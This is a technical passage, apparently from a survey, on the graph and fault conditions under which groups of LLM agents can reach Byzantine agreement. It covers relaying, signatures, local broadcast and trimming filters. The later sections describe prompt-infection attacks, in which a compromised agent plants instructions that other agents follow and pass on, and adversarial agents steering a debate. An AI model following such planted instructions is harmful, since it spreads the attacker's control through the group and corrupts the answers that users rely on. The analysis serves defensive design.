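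When f = 2, n = 2f = 4 agents are too few. Suppose two have input 0, two have input 1, and all of them follow the protocol. The pair with input 0 can't rule out that the other two are faulty and acting like honest agents with input 1, even if messages are signed, because acting this way requires no forgery. Validity therefore makes this pair output 0, and by the same reasoning the other pair outputs 1, so the agents disagree.

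If n is more than 2f, each agent can act as commander once, as in the unsigned protocol. A majority vote on the resulting list then works, because more than half of its entries come from honest agents.

These bounds assume synchronous rounds. Approximate agreement allows outputs to differ by a small chosen amount. If messages can take arbitrarily long, Vaidya and Tseng's conditions for approximate agreement are n > 3f and connectivity above f. Signatures still lower the required connectivity in this setting, but not the required number of agents.

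### Local broadcast

Under local broadcast, all neighbours of a sender receive the same message. The proof for the ring of four also fails, because it depends on d sending different messages to a and c.

Under local broadcast, agreement is possible exactly when the graph has connectivity at least ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 and every agent has at least 2f neighbours. The brackets mean rounding down. *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (Naqvi, Khan and Vaidya, 2018) showed that both conditions are necessary and that connectivity 2f is sufficient. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019) gave an algorithm that works whenever both conditions hold.

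A ring of five agents, numbered 1 to 5, meets the conditions for one fault. Agent 1 sends a message to agent 4 by two routes, one through agents 2 and 3 and the other through agent 5. If agent 3 changes the message before passing it on, agent 4 receives two different versions and can't tell which is right. But agent 2 is also a neighbour of agent 3, so it receives the altered version too and reports this to agent 1.

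Agent 1 can't tell whether agent 3 altered the message or agent 2 is falsely accusing it, but one of them is faulty, so agent 5 must be honest. Agent 1 can therefore trust whatever agent 4 sends through agent 5. In this ring, any two agents can communicate reliably in at least one direction, but not always in both.

The two conditions prevent different failures. To see why each agent needs 2f neighbours, suppose f = 1 and agent z has only one neighbour, y. Agent z has input 0, everyone else has input 1, and nobody is faulty. Everything z learns about the others comes through y, so z can't rule out that y is faulty and hiding that the others all have input 0. Validity would require z to output 0 in that case, so it must output 0 here too. The others must output 1 because z might be the faulty one, so the agents disagree. For larger f, an agent with 2f − 1 neighbours has the same problem. It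 can't rule out that f of them are faulty, and the rest of the group can't rule out that the agent and its other f − 1 neighbours are faulty.

A faulty agent in a cut now has to send both sides the same messages, so the impossibility proof can no longer split the cut into two halves. It needs three groups, any two of which could be faulty together. Each group can have about f/2 members, so a cut of ⌊3f/2⌋ agents is enough to prevent agreement, and the graph's connectivity must be greater than that.

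For f = 2, suppose three agents, p, q and r, separate the left side of a graph from the right.

| Run | Faulty agents | Inputs of the honest agents | What they must output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q and r | all 0 | 0, by validity |
| 2 | p and q | all 1 | 1, by validity |
| 3 | p and r | 0 on the left, 1 at q and on the right | the same value, by agreement |

The faulty agents can ensure that the left side receives the same messages in runs 1 and 3, and that the right side receives the same messages in runs 2 and 3. In run 3, the left side therefore outputs 0 and the right side outputs 1.

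Khan and Vaidya's algorithm shows why the two conditions together are enough. It goes through every possible set of up to f suspects in turn. For each set, all agents flood their current bit. Agents with one of the two bits keep it, and the others switch only if they receive that bit from f + 1 different agents, along paths that share no relay and have no suspect as a relay. At least one of those copies then comes from an honest agent through honest relays.

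If more than f agents have the bit that the algorithm would normally keep, the graph's connectivity guarantees these paths. The algorithm chooses that bit so that at most f/2 suspects have the other one. Removing those suspects still leaves connectivity f + 1, and the remaining suspects can start paths but not relay messages along them.

If f or fewer agents have that bit, the algorithm has them switch to the other bit instead. Each of these agents has at least 2f neighbours, and at most f − 1 of those neighbours share its bit, so at least f + 1 have the other bit and can send it directly.

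When the set of suspects includes all the faulty agents, the honest agents reach agreement, and later sets can't undo it. But the number of sets grows exponentially with f. Khan and colleagues also give an algorithm whose number of rounds grows only linearly with n, if the connectivity is at least 2f.

This table compares the required connectivity with the classical case of point-to-point links, on which a sender can tell each neighbour something different.

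| Faults (f) | Point-to-point links | Local broadcast | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2, with degree at least 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4, with degree at least 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5, with degree at least 6 | 4 |

A ring tolerates no faults with unsigned point-to-point links, but it tolerates one with either local broadcast or signatures. Either assumption also lowers the minimum number of agents from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. Under local broadcast, the connectivity requirement already guarantees that each agent has enough neighbours to tolerate one or two faults. For three faults, a graph can meet the connectivity requirement of 5 and still have an agent with only five neighbours, when six are needed.

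Khan and colleagues also considered groups in which only some of the faulty agents can equivocate. If t of the f faulty agents can, the required connectivity is ⌊3(f − t)/2⌋ + 2t + 1. For f = 3, that is 5 when none can equivocate, 6 when one or two can, and 7 when all three can. Even one agent that can equivocate raises the degree requirement from 2f to 2f + 1.

### One-way links

Ordinary connectivity treats every link as two-way, so it can't properly describe LLM systems in which one agent reads another's messages but not the reverse. In *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, Tseng and Vaidya (2013) found the exact condition that a network of one-way links must meet for Byzantine consensus with unsigned messages.

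For every choice of up to f agents as suspects, and every division of the remaining agents into left, right and middle groups, the left or the right group must receive messages directly from more than f non-suspect agents outside it. Only the middle group may be empty.

Suppose some division fails this test, the suspects are faulty, every agent on the left has input 0, and all the other honest agents have input 1. The suspects act towards the left as if everyone had input 0, and towards the right as if everyone had input 1. Agents on the left hear from at most f honest outsiders and can't rule out that those outsiders are the faulty ones, so they output 0. Agents on the right output 1 for the same reason.

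The condition implies that n is at least 3f + 1 and that each agent reads at least 2f + 1 others. For example, with f = 1, four agents could all read each other while a fifth reads three of them and nobody reads the fifth. The four can agree among themselves, and the fifth can adopt the majority answer of the three it reads, so the group reaches agreement. If the fifth read only two of the others and they disagreed, it couldn't tell which one to believe.

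Tseng and Vaidya give a more surprising example with 14 agents and f = 2. The agents form two complete groups of seven, with four links from the first group to the second and four links back. One pair of agents has a link in each direction, and the other six links join separate pairs. Reliable communication from one group to the other would need five separate paths, so four links are too few in either direction.

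The 14 agents can still agree. Whichever two are faulty, three links in at least one direction still have honest agents at both ends. The agents don't know which direction that is, so their algorithm tries every set of suspects. An agent adopts a value from the other group only if the value arrives along three separate paths that avoid the suspects.

Vaidya and Tseng found a simpler condition for one-way links when agents sign their messages. After any set of up to f agents is removed, the remaining agents must include exactly one group whose members can all reach each other and receive nothing from outside the group. That group must have at least f + 1 members. For f = 1, three agents that all read each other and a fourth that reads two of them are enough.

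A one-way chain fails this test because its first agent hears from nobody and forms a group of one. A hub that reads several workers fails too, because the workers never hear from anyone and so can't agree. The hub can still pick an answer for the group, but this depends on the hub being honest.

### Giving up some honest agents

Dwork, Peleg and colleagues (1986), in *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree*, called Dolev's theorem a "damning result for distributed computing". A network's connectivity can't exceed the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, so if each agent has ten neighbours, the network can guarantee agreement with at most four faults, however many agents it has.

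A weaker goal, almost-everywhere agreement, requires most of the honest agents to agree but allows some to be left out. For example, an agent whose ten neighbours are all faulty has no guaranteed way to learn what the others decided. The impossibility proof depends on a disagreement between honest agents separated by a small cut, so there is no contradiction if the agents on one side no longer have to agree with the rest.

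*Constant Degree Networks for Almost-Everywhere Reliable Transmission* (Bafna and Minzer, 2025) describes how much connectivity can be reduced when a protocol may leave out some agents. Dwork and colleagues built networks that tolerate on the order of n/log n faults and whose degree stays constant as n grows, but a constant fraction of the agents could be left out. Upfal showed in 1992 that constant-degree networks can tolerate a constant fraction of faulty agents, but the protocols needed exponential computation. Later networks had efficient protocols, but their degree grew slowly with n.

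Bafna and Minzer designed efficient protocols for constant-degree networks that tolerate a constant fraction of faults. If a fraction ε of the links is corrupted, the fraction of agents left out of the agreement is at most about a fixed power of ε, which shrinks as ε does. A faulty agent counts as corrupting all its links.

The construction starts with a network whose degree grows slowly and replaces each agent with a small network that has one member for each of the agent's links. Each member then needs only a few links. The small network spreads every incoming message among its members before passing it on, and the final recipient takes a majority vote among the members of its own small network. Repeating this replacement reduces the degree to a constant.

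A protocol designed for a complete graph can run on the result, but it must treat the agents left out as faulty. For unsigned Byzantine agreement, the faulty agents and the honest ones left out must therefore together make up less than a third of the group.

These results are about large networks and give no useful guarantee for a group of eight LLM agents. But the weaker goal suits LLM groups that end with a vote, because the vote can still be correct if a few honest agents miss the decision.

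### What an agent framework can supply

The software that runs LLM agents often provides local broadcast already. In the usual form of debate, it gives all of an agent's readers the same answer, so the agent can't equivocate. Agents can equivocate if they can send each other private messages, but a framework can prevent this by requiring all messages to go through a shared transcript that agents can add to but not edit.

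If every agent reads the whole transcript and n is more than 2f, one round and a majority vote are enough for agreement. But each agent then reads as much as it would in a complete graph.

If agents read only part of the transcript to save tokens, the local broadcast theorem applies as long as every agent is read by the agents it reads. In the ring of five, agent 2 could report agent 3 only because it saw what agent 3 passed on. When agents read randomly chosen peers, the author of a message may never see how its readers relay it, so the theorem's conditions for two-way links don't apply.

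The program around each agent can also hold a secret key, sign what the model writes, and check incoming signatures before any text enters a prompt. These checks use no tokens. The signature should cover the question and the round as well as the answer, or an attacker could reuse an old answer in a new discussion.

However, a signature is valid only for the exact text that was signed. If an LLM relay summarises a message, the original signature no longer matches, and the relay can only sign the summary as its own. Connectivity f + 1 is therefore enough only if the program forwards the original text unchanged.

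Keys can also leak. Gordon, Katz and colleagues point out in *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure* that existing signed protocols don't distinguish between a participant that breaks the rules and an honest one whose key has been stolen. An honest agent with a stolen key therefore counts as one of the f faults, and the protocol's guarantees don't cover it.

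Signatures prove who wrote a message, but not that it is true. The adversarial agent that Nilayam and colleagues tested never equivocated or forged anything, so it would have passed every check described here, as would a hallucinated answer.

The group also has to trust the transcript server. If all messages pass through it, the physical network is a star with the server at its hub, no matter which agents read each other's messages. A faulty server could show each agent a different transcript, which would bring equivocation back for the whole group. If agents sign their messages, the server can't alter them, but it can still hide different messages from different readers. A claim that such a group tolerates f faults therefore assumes that the server is not faulty.

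## What graph is needed when agents only filter their neighbours' values?

LLM agents in a debate read their neighbours' latest answers and update their own, and they rarely relay signed messages along planned paths. Control engineers have studied similar updates in groups of sensors and robots, where each agent holds a number and repeatedly moves it towards its neighbours' numbers. These agents need to know only their own links in the graph, but the graph must meet a stricter condition than connectivity 2f + 1.

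### The trimming filter

The simplest rule is for each agent to repeatedly replace its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. On a connected graph, the agents' numbers converge if all the agents are honest. But if one faulty agent never changes its number, all the others gradually converge to that number, however absurd it is.

A trimming filter limits this influence. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) analyses a version in which each agent discards the F highest and F lowest values it receives and averages the rest with its own. F is the number of faulty neighbours the agent is designed to tolerate. Such filters belong to the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family.

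*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) introduced a weighted form, W-MSR. An agent discards up to F values that are higher than its own and up to F that are lower. It can weight the remaining values differently, as long as the weights add up to 1 and each is at least a fixed positive minimum.

Suppose an agent holds 10, uses F = 1, and receives 4, 9, 12, 13 and 50. It discards 50 and 4, then averages 9, 12, 13 and its own 10 to get 11. Without the filter, it would move to 16.3. If the agent held 2 instead, W-MSR would discard only the 50, because no neighbour's value is lower than 2, and the agent would move to 8. The unweighted filter would discard the 4 as well, and the agent would move to 9.

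The filter doesn't identify faulty agents, so the 50 may have come from an honest one, and a faulty value can survive. But if a surviving faulty value is higher than the agent's own, the agent has discarded F other values at least as high. At most F neighbours are faulty, including the one that sent the surviving value, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour. The surviving value therefore lies between two honest values, the agent's own and that neighbour's. The same reasoning applies to low values.

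As a result, honest agents never leave the range of their starting values, whatever the graph, but a faulty agent can still influence where in that range they end up. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with one faulty agent that tried to drag the others out of their starting range. It succeeded when the others used plain averaging but failed when they used W-MSR. Even then, it could have steered the group to any value inside the range by holding that value constant.

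### Approximate agreement

Relaying protocols can give exact agreement after a fixed number of rounds, but trimming gives only approximate agreement. On a suitable graph, the honest agents' values come within any chosen distance ε of each other after enough rounds, but may never become equal.

Filtering can be slow. For four fully linked agents with at most one faulty, Vaidya and colleagues' bound guarantees that the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks by at least a quarter each round. If the gap starts at 1, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.01 only after 17 rounds. Lamport and colleagues' procedure gives the same four agents exact agreement in two rounds.

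*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) puts trimming filters around LLM agents. It points out that the distinction between approximate and exact agreement disappears if agents can only propose whole numbers, since two whole numbers less than 1 apart are equal. Rounding at the end doesn't have the same effect, because 10.49 and 10.51 round to different numbers.

Averaging also satisfies a different kind of validity. Honest agents that start at 0 and 1 may settle on 0.5, which is within their starting range but is not any agent's input. That is fine for a temperature reading, but not when 0 and 1 stand for two answers to a question, because 0.5 is then not an answer.

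### Two groups that stay apart

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a type of graph that is well connected but on which the filter fails. Take eight agents in two groups, 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. Each agent is linked to every other agent in its group and to one partner in the other group (1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8), which makes 16 links in total.

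This graph has connectivity 4. Removing three agents breaks at most three of the four links between the groups, so at least one remains, and the agents left in each group are still linked to each other. Eight agents with connectivity 4 can tolerate one Byzantine fault by relaying.

Now suppose the agents only filter, with F = 1. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 1. Agent 1 receives three 0s from its own group and a 1 from agent 5. The 1 is the only value higher than its own, so agent 1 discards it and stays at 0. The other agents in its group do the same, and those in the second group discard the single 0 they receive and stay at 1. The values never change, even though no agent is faulty.

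More connectivity doesn't necessarily help. The graph with two groups of fifty has connectivity 50, enough to tolerate 24 faults by relaying, but the filter still fails at F = 1. LeBlanc and colleagues give a version with two groups of four, in which every agent has two links to the other group. It has connectivity 5, and the filter fails in the same way at F = 2.

In all of these graphs, many links join the two groups, but no agent has more than F links to the other group. An agent that only filters must rely on its own links, because using those of other members of its group requires relaying.

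### Robustness

LeBlanc and colleagues measure what is missing with a property called r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. The two groups don't have to include every agent. The graph with two groups of four is only 1-robust.

To see why the definition compares two groups, suppose the honest agents have stopped getting closer together, with some near the top of the remaining range and others near the bottom. If an agent in the top group has F + 1 honest neighbours outside that group, it discards at most F of their lower values, so it keeps at least one and moves down. Likewise, an agent in the bottom group with F + 1 honest neighbours outside its group moves up. If the graph guarantees such an agent in at least one of the groups, agents keep moving out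 until one group is empty, which contradicts the assumption that the range had stopped shrinking.

An r-robust graph has connectivity at least r, and each of its agents has at least r neighbours. The reverse doesn't hold, and a more connected graph can even be less robust. LeBlanc and colleagues give one graph with connectivity 5 that is only 2-robust and another with connectivity 3 that is 3-robust. A graph of n agents can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust, because if we split the agents into two groups as evenly as possible, no agent has more than ⌈n/2⌉ neighbours in the other group.

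If the two groups of four gain one extra link, between agents 1 and 6, agent 1 receives two 1s, discards one of them, and moves to 0.2. The graph is now 2-robust, and the two groups converge as long as no agent is faulty.

### How much robustness is enough?

The graph needed depends on how many agents are faulty and whether they can equivocate. One assumption is that at most F agents in the whole group are faulty. The F-local assumption instead allows each non-faulty agent up to F faulty neighbours, whatever the total. It suits large networks, where many agents may be faulty but an attacker is unlikely to control most of any one agent's neighbours.

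LeBlanc and colleagues use "malicious" for a faulty agent that sends the same value to all its neighbours, as local broadcast would force it to do. They give these conditions for W-MSR:

| Faulty agents | Limit on faults | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | F in total | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust |
| Malicious | F-local | (F + 1)-robust | (2F + 1)-robust |
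| Byzantine | F in total, or F-local | The honest agents and the links among them form an (F + 1)-robust graph, whichever agents are faulty | The same condition, which every (2F + 1)-robust graph meets |

The two-parameter version in the first row also counts how many agents have enough neighbours outside their own group. A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s agents across the two groups do. With s = 1, this is ordinary r-robustness. The count matters because the agents with enough outside neighbours could all be faulty, but if there are at least F + 1 of them, at least one is honest.

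With the extra link, the two groups of four form a (2, 2)-robust graph, so they tolerate one malicious agent. Suppose agent 1 is faulty and sends 0 to everyone. Agent 6 then receives 0 from both agent 1 and agent 2, discards one of the 0s, and moves towards the first group.

But if agent 1 can equivocate, it can send 0 to its own group and 1 to the other. Agent 6 then receives only one 0, from agent 2, and discards it, so the two groups keep different values. Without agent 1, the seven honest agents again have at most one link each to the other group, so the graph fails the condition for Byzantine faults.

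A (2F + 1)-robust graph avoids this problem. Of an agent's 2F + 1 outside neighbours, up to F may be faulty and the filter may discard F more, so at least one honest value remains. LeBlanc and colleagues show that 2F-robustness is not always enough. In their counterexample, F = 1 and one agent reads only two others, one of them faulty. The faulty one repeats the agent's own value, so the agent discards the only honest value it receives. Another agent can be stuck at a different value in the same way.

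Yet some graphs work without being (2F + 1)-robust. A complete graph of four agents can tolerate one Byzantine fault by filtering, although no four-agent graph is more than 2-robust. A (2F + 1)-robust graph must have at least 4F + 1 agents, whereas a complete graph needs only 3F + 1 to tolerate F faults. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger condition as a trade-off for an algorithm that is easy to compute.

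### The exact condition for one-way links

Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition for at most F Byzantine faults in total, when links may be one-way. It divides the agents into up to F suspects and left, right and middle groups, as Tseng and Vaidya's condition for exact agreement does. For every such division, at least one of these must be true:

- Some agent on the left reads at least F + 1 agents from the middle and right groups.
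- Some agent on the right reads at least F + 1 agents from the left and middle groups.

When agents only filter their neighbours' values, a single member of a group has to read F + 1 outsiders, whereas for exact agreement it was enough for the group's members to hear from F + 1 outsiders between them. Tseng and Vaidya's graph of two complete groups of seven fails this condition for F = 2, because an agent would have to read three members of the other group and none reads more than one.

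Suppose some division fails the test. All agents on the left hold 0, all on the right hold 1, and those in the middle hold values in between. The suspects are faulty, and send −1 to the left and 2 to the right. An agent on the left receives −1 from the suspects, 0 from its own group, and possibly higher values from at most F others. It can't tell whether the suspects or those others are faulty. Moving below 0 would take it outside the honest range if the suspects are faulty, and moving above 0 would do so if the others are. It therefore has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, agents on the right stay at 1, so the next round starts the same way.

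The argument applies to any rule, including trimming, that computes an agent's new value from only its current value and the latest messages, and always keeps it in the honest range. Vaidya and colleagues also prove that trimming works whenever the condition holds, so no other rule of this kind can succeed on a graph where trimming fails. To succeed on such a graph, agents need to remember earlier rounds or relay messages.

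As with exact agreement, n must be more than 3F and each agent must read at least 2F + 1 others, but these conditions aren't enough. If eight agents sit at the corners of a cube and the edges are their links, every agent has three neighbours and the connectivity is 3. But each agent on one face has only one link to the opposite face, so the two faces can keep different values, just like the two groups of four.

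Vaidya and colleagues describe a "core network" that does work, in which 2F + 1 agents are all linked to each other and every other agent is linked to all 2F + 1. For eight agents and one fault, this takes 18 links.

| Graph of eight agents | Links | Connectivity | Robustness | Byzantine faults tolerated by relaying | Byzantine faults tolerated by filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
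| Two groups of four | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two groups of four with one extra link | 17 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Core network with a core of three | 18 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete graph | 28 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Counting links leaves out some of the communication, because agents relaying on the cube must also forward copies of each other's messages. On the core network, each agent reads each neighbour once per round.

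*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) combines the two approaches by letting agents relay values over several links and then filter what they receive. In the two groups of four, relaying over two links would let each agent hear from all four members of the other group instead of one.

### Checking and building robust graphs

Efficient algorithms can find a graph's connectivity, but none is known for robustness. The direct method checks every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents. Seven agents have 966 such pairs, and twenty have about 1.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. One pair that fails the check is enough to show that a graph isn't r-robust, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm, for every graph, that no such pair exists. Checking the partition condition directly also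 takes a lot of computation, and Anand and Pappas did so by listing every partition.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between connectivity and robustness mostly disappears in large random graphs. When each possible link is equally likely, a graph becomes r-robust at about the same density of links at which its connectivity reaches r. This result describes graphs as the number of agents grows, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular random graph of eight agents is robust. It also doesn't cover designed graphs. If a designer divides agents into teams with only a few links between them, the agents can get stuck without agreeing.

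If agents pick new peers each round, the graph doesn't have to be robust in every round. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the filter still works if the graph is robust enough at least once in every fixed number of rounds. In their 14-agent simulation, they removed about half of the one-way links at random in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest agents still converged, but more slowly.

Building a robust graph is often easier than checking whether a given graph is robust. An r-robust graph stays r-robust if we add agents one at a time and link each to r existing agents. In *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, Lee and Panagou (2025) worked out the minimum number of links n agents need for the highest possible robustness, which is r = n/2, rounded up.

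- If n is odd, link r + 1 agents to each other, then link each of the remaining r − 2 agents to any r of them. This takes 3r(r − 1)/2 links.
- If n is even, choose r agents and link each of them to everyone. Then remove (r − 2)/2 links, rounded up, between pairs of the chosen agents, with no agent in more than one pair.

For eight agents, this gives a 4-robust graph with 21 links, compared with 28 in the complete graph.

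For seven agents, r is 4 and the minimum is 18 of the 21 possible links. One such graph has four core agents, all linked to each other (6 links), and three outer agents, each linked to all four core agents (12 links). This fits the rule for odd n because the core and any one outer agent are five agents all linked to each other.

The graph is 4-robust because, given any two separate groups of agents, the smaller one has a member with at least four neighbours outside it. The smaller group has at most three members. If one is a core agent, it is linked to all six other agents, and at most two of them are in its group, which leaves at least four outside. If all are outer agents, each is linked to all four core agents, which are outside the group.

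A 4-robust graph of seven agents needs at least 18 links. Lee and Panagou prove that such a graph must contain five agents that are all linked to each other, which takes 10 links. If the agents are split into these five and the other two, 4-robustness requires some agent to have at least four neighbours outside its own group. Each of the five has at most two outside neighbours, so one of the other two must have at least four links to the five. If that agent is then moved into the larger group, the same argument shows that the last agent must have at least four links to the group of six, which brings the total to at least 10 + 4 + 4 = 18.

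*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimal graph of this kind for seven LLM agents, with a filter that scores answers instead of sorting numbers.

The 18-link graph has three fewer links than the complete graph of seven agents. Both are 4-robust, but with numerical filtering the complete graph tolerates two Byzantine faults and the 18-link graph only one. This is because an outer agent in the 18-link graph reads four others, and it would need to read five to tolerate two faults. If two core agents are faulty and repeat the outer agent's own value back to it, the filter can discard both of the honest values it receives.

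## Do hallucinating and manipulated LLM agents fit the Byzantine fault model?

A Byzantine agent may do anything, so every failure of an LLM agent fits the definition. But the theorems also assume that at most f agents fail, that the same agents stay faulty throughout, that all the others follow the protocol exactly, and that honest relays pass messages on unchanged. LLM agents can break each of these assumptions. When they do, 3f + 1 agents and connectivity 2f + 1 are sometimes more than the group needs and sometimes not enough to guarantee agreement.

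### Wrong answers and conflicting answers

Lee and colleagues count an LLM agent as Byzantine if it acts for an attacker or if it follows the protocol but gets the answer wrong. The other agents can't tell these cases apart. A mistaken agent usually does less damage, though, because it gives everyone the same wrong answer.

Engineers had already drawn this distinction for flight-control computers. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, classified faults by what the receivers get. Their classes fit LLM agents well. The table's last column assumes synchronous rounds, a complete graph and no signatures.

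| Failure of an LLM agent | Fault class | Agents needed to tolerate f of them |
|---|---|---|
| The call times out for every reader, or returns obvious garbage | Manifest | f + 1 |
| Every reader gets the same hallucinated answer | Symmetric | 2f + 1 |
| Different readers get different answers | Arbitrary | 3f + 1 |

If all faults are symmetric, one round and a majority vote are enough, as when every agent reads the whole of a shared transcript.

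Lincoln and Rushby's algorithm also handles mixtures of faults. With *m* rounds of cross-checking, it tolerates *a* arbitrary, *s* symmetric and *c* manifest faults if *n* > 2(*a* + *s*) + *c* + *m* and *m* ≥ *a*. Six agents can therefore tolerate one that equivocates plus one that sends everyone the same wrong value, whereas the classical bound allows only one fault. Such results are easy to get wrong. An earlier algorithm for mixed faults had a published proof but failed with five processors and two faults.

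Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* that LLM groups need only 2f + 1 agents. In their design, several models do the same small task and a program picks the most common answer. They classify LLM errors as crash faults because the models aren't trying to defeat the vote. This classification is wrong because a crashed machine never sends anything false, but 2f + 1 is also the right number for symmetric faults. If each agent errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong about 0.12% of the time. Thirteen agents meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 errors per million.

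This argument requires every agent to work from the same data. Lincoln and Rushby point out that voting doesn't protect data that comes from a single source. If only one agent has read a contract, the others can't work out for themselves what it contains, and that agent could tell each of them something different.

An agent can also equivocate by accident. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 198 science questions three times each with identical prompts. For the same question, 22.4% of answer pairs differed. A framework that calls the model separately for each reader could therefore send conflicting answers even without an attack, so it should generate one answer and copy it to everyone.

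If it does, the classical requirements are too strict for hallucinations. Agreement then requires only an honest majority instead of at least 3f + 1 agents, and the lower connectivity needed under local broadcast instead of 2f + 1.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Byzantine agreement doesn't require faults to be independent. Its guarantee covers any f faulty agents, even if they all fail for the same reason. But correlated errors make it hard to choose f.

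Suppose each of seven agents is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, more than two are wrong on only about 2.6% of questions, so f = 2 looks reasonable. If they always err together, all seven are wrong on 10% of questions, and adding copies raises the number of faulty agents on those questions by as much as it raises n.

Real groups fall somewhere in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that, on competition mathematics, a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. It estimates that the votes of N agents are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Giving the copies different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem.

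Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

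Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

The errors of top models were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six top ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate. The mixed group's majority vote did worse than the three top models on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and better on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

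In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine somewhat older models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or was neutral towards it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If each wrong answer counts as a fault, these items exceeded the classical bound, under which nine agents tolerate at most two faults.

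Correlation also invalidates the Six Sigma calculation. Patel and colleagues claim that their design can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but their own formula contradicts this. It puts the group's error rate at no more than (1 − ρ) times the rate for independent agents, plus ρ times the error rate of a single agent, where ρ is the correlation. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. At that value and a 5% error rate, the last term alone is 0.4%, more than a thousand times their target. To guarantee the target with thirteen agents, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

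The classical bound is therefore too lax when a designer sets f from individual error rates. Adding agents or links does not help on a question that misleads every agent.

### Faults that spread through messages

Lincoln and Rushby assume that no processor changes its fault status during a run. If one fails midway, they count it as arbitrary-faulty for the whole run. So f has to include every agent that becomes faulty before the run ends.

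This requirement is modest for aircraft computers, because a faulty machine doesn't break its neighbour by sending it a bad number. But an LLM agent's message can contain instructions that the receiving agent follows. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an attack called prompt infection, which Lee and Tiwari reported in 2024. A compromised agent includes a malicious prompt in its messages, and agents that follow it pass it on.

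Suppose seven agents run the three-round procedure that tolerates two faults, and one is compromised at the start. If it converts one reader in round 1, and either of those two converts another agent in round 2, three agents are faulty in round 3, one more than the procedure tolerates.

Classical guarantees hold for LLM networks if f is at least the final number of faulty agents, though it is hard to know that number in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that the guarantees don't apply because infections can change the number of compromised agents.

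Distributed computing has a theory of faults that move. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) compares models in which an attacker controls at most f machines at a time but can switch machines between rounds. Agreement among n machines requires n > 3f if the attacker can move only along with messages, much as a virus would. It requires n > 6f if the attacker moves freely and the machines it leaves don't notice that it has gone and still send the messages it prepared.

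In these models, the attacker must give up one machine to take another, so the total never exceeds f. A malicious prompt can copy itself to another agent while the first stays compromised, so the total can grow past f. The models also assume that a machine recovers its correct program from protected memory once the attacker leaves. Restarting an LLM agent with a clean prompt is similar, but the agent may read the malicious message again if it is still in the transcript. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes groups that still failed after defenders had detected and repaired the original attackers, because infected agents also pass on harmful information.

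Agents that read a malicious message aren't always infected by it. In the *Mind Viruses* (2026) experiments, the infection rate varied by model and fell sharply when the agents believed that messages came from social media. Explicit warnings stopped the spread completely. But attackers can write new messages, so success against the ones tested doesn't put a limit on f.

A program could instead forward only answers in a fixed format, such as a letter from A to D. That leaves no room for instructions but also prevents agents from reading each other's reasoning. When agents exchange free text, the classical bound is too lax if f counts only the agents compromised at the start. How far an infection spreads then depends partly on the communication graph.

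### Agents that change their minds

Changing an answer isn't a fault in itself. In the Phase King protocol, honest agents give up their own opinion when too few others share it. The theorem requires only that they switch exactly when the protocol's rules require it.

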